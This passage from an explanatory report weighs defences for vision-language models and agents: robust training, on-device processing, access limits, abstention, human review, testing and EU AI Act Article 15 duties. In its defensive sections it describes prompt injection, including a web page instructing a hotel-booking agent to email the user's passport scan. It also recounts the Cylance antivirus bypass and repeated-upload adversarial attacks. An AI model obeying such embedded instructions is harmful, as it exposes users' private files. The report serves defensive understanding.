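Developers can estimate how many images an attacker could alter. If outsiders can alter at most 5% of the images, the standard model in the example performs better even when they attack all of those images, provided that all errors are equally harmful. If errors on attacked images are ten times as harmful as other errors, the robust model is the better choice.

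The break-even share also depends on how strong the attacks are. The standard model's 0% accuracy applies to attackers with full access to the model. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time in realistic conditions. At that rate, the standard model would still get about 50% of attacked images right. The robust model would get at most 65% right, its accuracy on clean images, so its advantage on attacked images would be at most 15 points and the break-even share would rise to at least 40%.

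An average can also hide large differences between people. Suppose 90% of users send ordinary pictures and 10% send unusual ones, such as scans of rare anatomy. Assume the overall figures are the same as before and an attacker alters 20% of each group's images.

| Group | Clean accuracy, standard → robust model | Robust accuracy, standard → robust model | Overall accuracy, standard model | Overall accuracy, robust model |
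|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures (90%) | 75% → 70% | 0% → 43% | 60% | 64.6% |
| Unusual pictures (10%) | 75% → 20% | 0% → 13% | 60% | 18.6% |
| Everyone | 75% → 65% | 0% → 40% | 60% | 60% |

The models perform equally well on average, but switching to the robust one would make the system almost useless for a tenth of users. Developers can't tell from published averages whether this happens, so they should repeat the calculation for each group and each serious type of error. They should also check who would be worse off, since a company may gain from fewer successful frauds while its customers suffer from more everyday mistakes.

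### Holding fewer pictures

A company can't leak or misuse image data it never receives, so an app that needs only the total on a receipt can ask the user to photograph just that part. A form-reading service can black out fields it doesn't use. For written medical notes, OpenNotes' *How to use artificial intelligence (AI) and large language models (LLMs)* advises patients to remove anything that identifies them before they paste the notes into an AI tool.

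Removing details takes time and may remove context the model needs. It also works better for names and numbers than for location, which a model can often infer from the remaining clues, as the GeoCloak study found.

Processing pictures on the user's own device keeps them off the company's servers. The device has limited memory and power, so the model has to be small, and small models are often less accurate. A phone could probably run the privacy classifier S2P, but not the largest chat models. A company can also use a small model on the phone to find and cover private details before the picture goes to a larger model elsewhere. Any details the small model misses would still leave the phone.

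Running a model on the device can make adversarial attacks easier, because anyone who owns the device can try to extract the model's weights. Raff and colleagues consider robust training most useful in this situation and after a data theft. They cite Cylance's antivirus program, which customers had on their own computers. Researchers reverse-engineered its list of trusted files and added text from that list to malicious files, which the program then classified as harmless. A company that moves processing onto phones for privacy may therefore have a stronger reason to accept the lower accuracy of a robust model.

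Deleting pictures sooner limits how much a leak can expose. A service that receives 10,000 pictures a day holds about 300,000 at any time if it deletes them after 30 days, but only 10,000 if it deletes them after one day. Deletion doesn't help if an intruder copies the pictures as they arrive.

Early deletion also makes errors harder to investigate. If a patient complains two months later about a wrong answer, the developer can't rerun the scan to find out whether the model, the upload or an attack caused the error. The developer could keep the model's answer, its version number and simple measurements such as image size and sharpness instead of the pictures. These records would often show that errors began with a software update, but they wouldn't reveal a misleading label in a photograph.

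### Restricting attackers and agents

Raff and colleagues recommend restricting access to a model before making it more robust. A service can require a credit card or a verified account, which makes repeated attempts more expensive and easier to trace. It can also limit near-identical uploads, which would interrupt attacks like those in B-AVIBench that try many versions of one picture. This limit wouldn't stop an attacker who prepared the picture on an open model with a similar encoder and uploaded it once.

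They also suggest retraining a model regularly, for example every quarter, so that attacks designed for the old version become less effective. This may help less if the developer retrains only the language model and keeps the vision encoder frozen. All these measures inconvenience honest users or create extra work for the developer.

This argument is most convincing when an attacker has an easier way to do the same damage. Somebody who can secretly alter a hospital's scans could probably alter the written diagnosis too. It is less convincing for embedded-text attacks on agents, where the attacker needs only a place to put the text.

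Limiting what an agent can access works even when the false text misleads the model. Suppose an agent is comparing hotel prices and a web page contains an instruction to email the user's passport scan to a stranger. An agent that can open only the browser can't find the scan or send an email. If the task does require email, the surrounding program can restrict the agent to addresses the user has typed and ask the user to confirm before the agent sends an attachment.

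Limiting an agent's access and requiring confirmation make it less convenient to use. An agent without access to the user's files can't fill in a visa application, and a user who has to confirm every step may start approving requests without reading them. Developers can reduce the number of requests by having the agent ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending, paying, publishing or deleting. Limits on what can be accessed and sent might also have prevented OpenAI's leak of user images.

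A related safeguard is to make the model treat text in an image as data, not instructions. The model may report that a page contains the sentence "delete all files", but it should act only on the user's own message. Developers can train the model to make this distinction or use a second program to look for suspicious instructions. Defences tested on web agents stopped obvious pop-ups but mostly failed against other false instructions. The distinction also causes problems when a user photographs a list of instructions and asks the agent to carry them out. It therefore makes sense to combine such defences with strict limits on access.

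### Letting the model decline to answer

A model can avoid some errors by declining to answer when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention or selective prediction. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) applies it to the separate claims in a vision-language model's answer. Each claim gets a score for how well the image seems to support it, and the model states only claims that reach a threshold. Two quantities describe the result:

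- coverage is the share of claims the model states;
- risk is the share of stated claims that are wrong.

To choose the threshold, the developer needs a calibration set, a collection of claims that people have already checked. Suppose it contains 1,000 claims and the developer wants a risk of no more than 10%. The figures here are invented. The upper limits allow for chance and for the developer comparing three thresholds.

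| Threshold | Claims stated | Wrong | Observed risk | Upper limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 700 | 63 | 9% | about 12% |
| 0.7 | 500 | 30 | 6% | about 9% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 9 | 3% | about 6% |

The developer picks 0.7, the lowest threshold whose upper limit on the risk is under the 10% target. At 0.6, the observed risk meets the target, but the true risk could easily be above it. At 0.7, the model outputs half of its claims.

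This guarantee requires new images to resemble the calibration set, so it can fail when a hospital buys a different scanner or an attacker alters the pictures. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for useful confidence scores. Raising the threshold should steadily reduce errors, and confidence should fall when the evidence gets worse, for example when a video has fewer frames. Qwen failed the second condition in the driving study because its confidence did not fall under glare.

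Even with suitable scores, abstaining can make a model much less useful. *SIEVES* (2026) tests a scoring method that uses the visual evidence behind an answer. Pixel-Reasoner, one of the models in the study, gets about half of the questions right when it must answer them all. The table shows how many it can answer at different tolerated error rates, using either this scoring method or the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer.

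| Tolerated share of wrong answers | Questions answered with SIEVES | Questions answered with word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 41.1% | 3.0% |

If a company accepted a 10% error rate, the model would answer about 99 of every 1,000 questions and leave the other 901 for someone else. A more accurate model would answer more questions at the same error rate.

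A better confidence score reduces errors more on some tasks than on others. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested text-only models that checked their own answers. When Qwen-7B answered 80% of the questions on ARC-Challenge, a science test, its error rate was 27.1% with self-checking and 36.9% with a score based on average word probability. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the gap was smaller, at 39.5% and 44.4%, and another simple probability score did better than both, at 37.5%. Developers need to test a score on their own task before relying on it.

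### Sending doubtful cases to a person

When a model abstains, developers can send the question to a person, who may have context the model lacks. Medical students did far better than the best model on images of rare anatomy, for example. But they answered without seeing a model's diagnosis, so their results don't show how well they would correct one.

Reviewers can correct only the errors that are sent to them. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. If its confidence score flags 40 of the wrong answers for review and reviewers correct 90% of those, they fix 36 errors and 64 remain. Better reviewers could fix at most four more, because the model was confident about the other 60 and those were never flagged.

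People can also trust a model too readily, which is known as automation bias. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) lists automation bias and inadequate means for people to intervene among the risks that the EU AI Act addresses. A doctor who reads the model's diagnosis first may look at the scan less carefully. The clinic could ask the doctor to record an opinion before seeing the model's answer, but this would take up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

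Review takes a lot of staff time when a model abstains often. At a 10% error rate, Pixel-Reasoner answered only about 10% of questions, so a service with 10,000 questions a day would send about 9,000 to reviewers. At two minutes each, that is 300 hours of work a day. In a car, there may be no time for review.

A human reviewer can't see an adversarial perturbation, but can notice that the model's answer doesn't match the picture. The reviewer has to see the picture to do this, so human review can conflict with privacy, as it did when people labelled smart-glasses footage. A developer can limit the exposure by covering irrelevant parts of the picture, keeping review within the organisation that already holds the picture, and telling users that a person may see what they upload.

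### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

A published benchmark can't show how a model will perform with a particular hospital's scanner or company's forms. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers first decide which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

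They illustrate this with two systems that detect disease in medical images, each tested for a problem that the other's test would have missed. One looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers were mainly concerned about a change of patients and equipment, so they trained it on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones.

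The measure of success also has to fit the system's purpose. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children with a system for spotting shoplifters. The filter should let through as few harmful videos as possible, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop may accept false alarms if the system catches most thieves. A single accuracy figure might not show a serious change in either system.

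A hospital could take a few hundred scans with confirmed diagnoses, run them through its own software, and repeat the test after realistic changes such as compression, a different slice order or a missing slice. It should count how many of the software's diagnoses change as well as measure average accuracy, because gains and losses can cancel out in the average. Such tests need expert labels and real patient data, so the hospital also has to protect the test set.

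Testing can't cover everything that changes after release. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists checks that can help, including monitoring for drift, a gradual change in the incoming data. A drop in average image sharpness, for instance, might indicate a dirty lens. Another check, chaos engineering, deliberately causes faults under controlled conditions to see whether the system recovers.

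Drift monitoring would probably miss a few attacked images, because they look like all the others. Raff and colleagues recommend also having people determine the correct answers for a random sample of inputs. If 300 randomly chosen cases contained no errors, the developer could be about 95% confident that successful attacks made up less than 1% of all inputs. These audits detect attacks best when the model is already very accurate. A model that gets a quarter of ordinary images wrong will produce about 75 errors in a sample of that size, and a few attacks would be very hard to pick out among them.

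### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text of the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which apply to high-risk systems and not to every vision-language model. High-risk uses include some in health care, employment and law enforcement. Developers of such systems must

- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep it consistent throughout the system's life;
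- declare the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use;
- make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backup plans;
- protect it against outsiders who try to change its behaviour or results.

Where appropriate, this protection must cover adversarial examples, tampering with training data and attacks on confidentiality. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the article is more about how a system behaves when somebody interferes with it than about theft of the model. The legal duty would therefore include making a high-risk agent resistant to false instructions in a screenshot.

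Buyers can compare models by their declared accuracy, but this figure can mislead them if it covers only clean images. In the break-even example, the standard model's declared accuracy would be 75% and the robust model's 65%, although the standard model gets every attacked image wrong. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both accuracy and robustness but has no rule for trading one against the other.

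Developers have more time to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems than the EU originally planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as reasons for amending the Act. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so many diagnostic systems will fall under the later date.

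Developers must also monitor high-risk systems after release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, but must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline.

The main criticism of Article 15 is that its terms are too vague. Tamponi and colleagues note that the article contains no parameters, metrics or thresholds, so a developer can't tell whether 40% robust accuracy is enough, or at what perturbation budget it should be measured. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), the Act's explanatory recitals link the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The state of the art in adversarial robustness is disputed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU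 Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2024) also finds shortcomings in the provisions and a gap between the legal terms and those of machine-learning research.

Standards are meant to supply the missing detail. They are voluntary, but authorities presume that a developer who follows an official one complies with the Act. Tamponi and colleagues found that the only robustness standard the EU had adopted by then gave just a general overview of tests for neural networks. They expected the planned standards to be too general as well, and warned that developers could pick convenient tests and comply only superficially.

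Some vagueness is unavoidable, because a fixed threshold would suit few systems. A limit on pixel changes wouldn't help a hospital whose model changes its diagnosis when a scan's slices are in reverse order. Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose common principles with separate standards for each field, and a shared collection of tests that developers can add to as methods change. Until something like this exists, developers can at least document which changes they tested, why they chose them and how much accuracy the model lost.

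### Scans that American patients upload themselves

In the United States, the legal protection of a medical scan depends on who holds it. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how doctors, hospitals and insurers disclose medical records, and violations can lead to fines or prison. But PBS's *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot for* explains that HIPAA doesn't apply to companies that design chatbots. If a patient downloads an X-ray from a hospital and uploads it to a chat assistant, the company that receives it usually doesn't have to follow HIPAA.

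Many people ask AI to explain their medical information. Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI to decode their medical* describes a 77-year-old woman in Wisconsin who asked Claude to explain the results of an imaging study and felt better prepared for her next appointment. *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot* (Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen, 2026) discusses such benefits and the risks of privacy violations and discrimination when patients upload whole health records. In Harvard Law School's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT*, Cohen says that using a chatbot is not the same as getting a second opinion from a clinician.

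Patients who upload scans depend largely on each company's own policies. The National Law Review warns that a privacy policy may allow the company to share the information with third parties, and that few people read such policies closely. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic say they store health information separately, give it extra protection and don't train their models on it. It adds that users have to opt in and can disconnect at any time, which suggests these promises apply to dedicated health features. A scan uploaded to an ordinary chat may fall under the general settings, which in ChatGPT allow training unless the user has opted out.

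Developers can reduce this risk without a change in the law. An assistant could recognise a medical scan, offer to remove the patient's name from the picture and the file, and apply the stricter health settings automatically. This would require a reliable detector, but a false alarm would do little harm beyond an unnecessary question.
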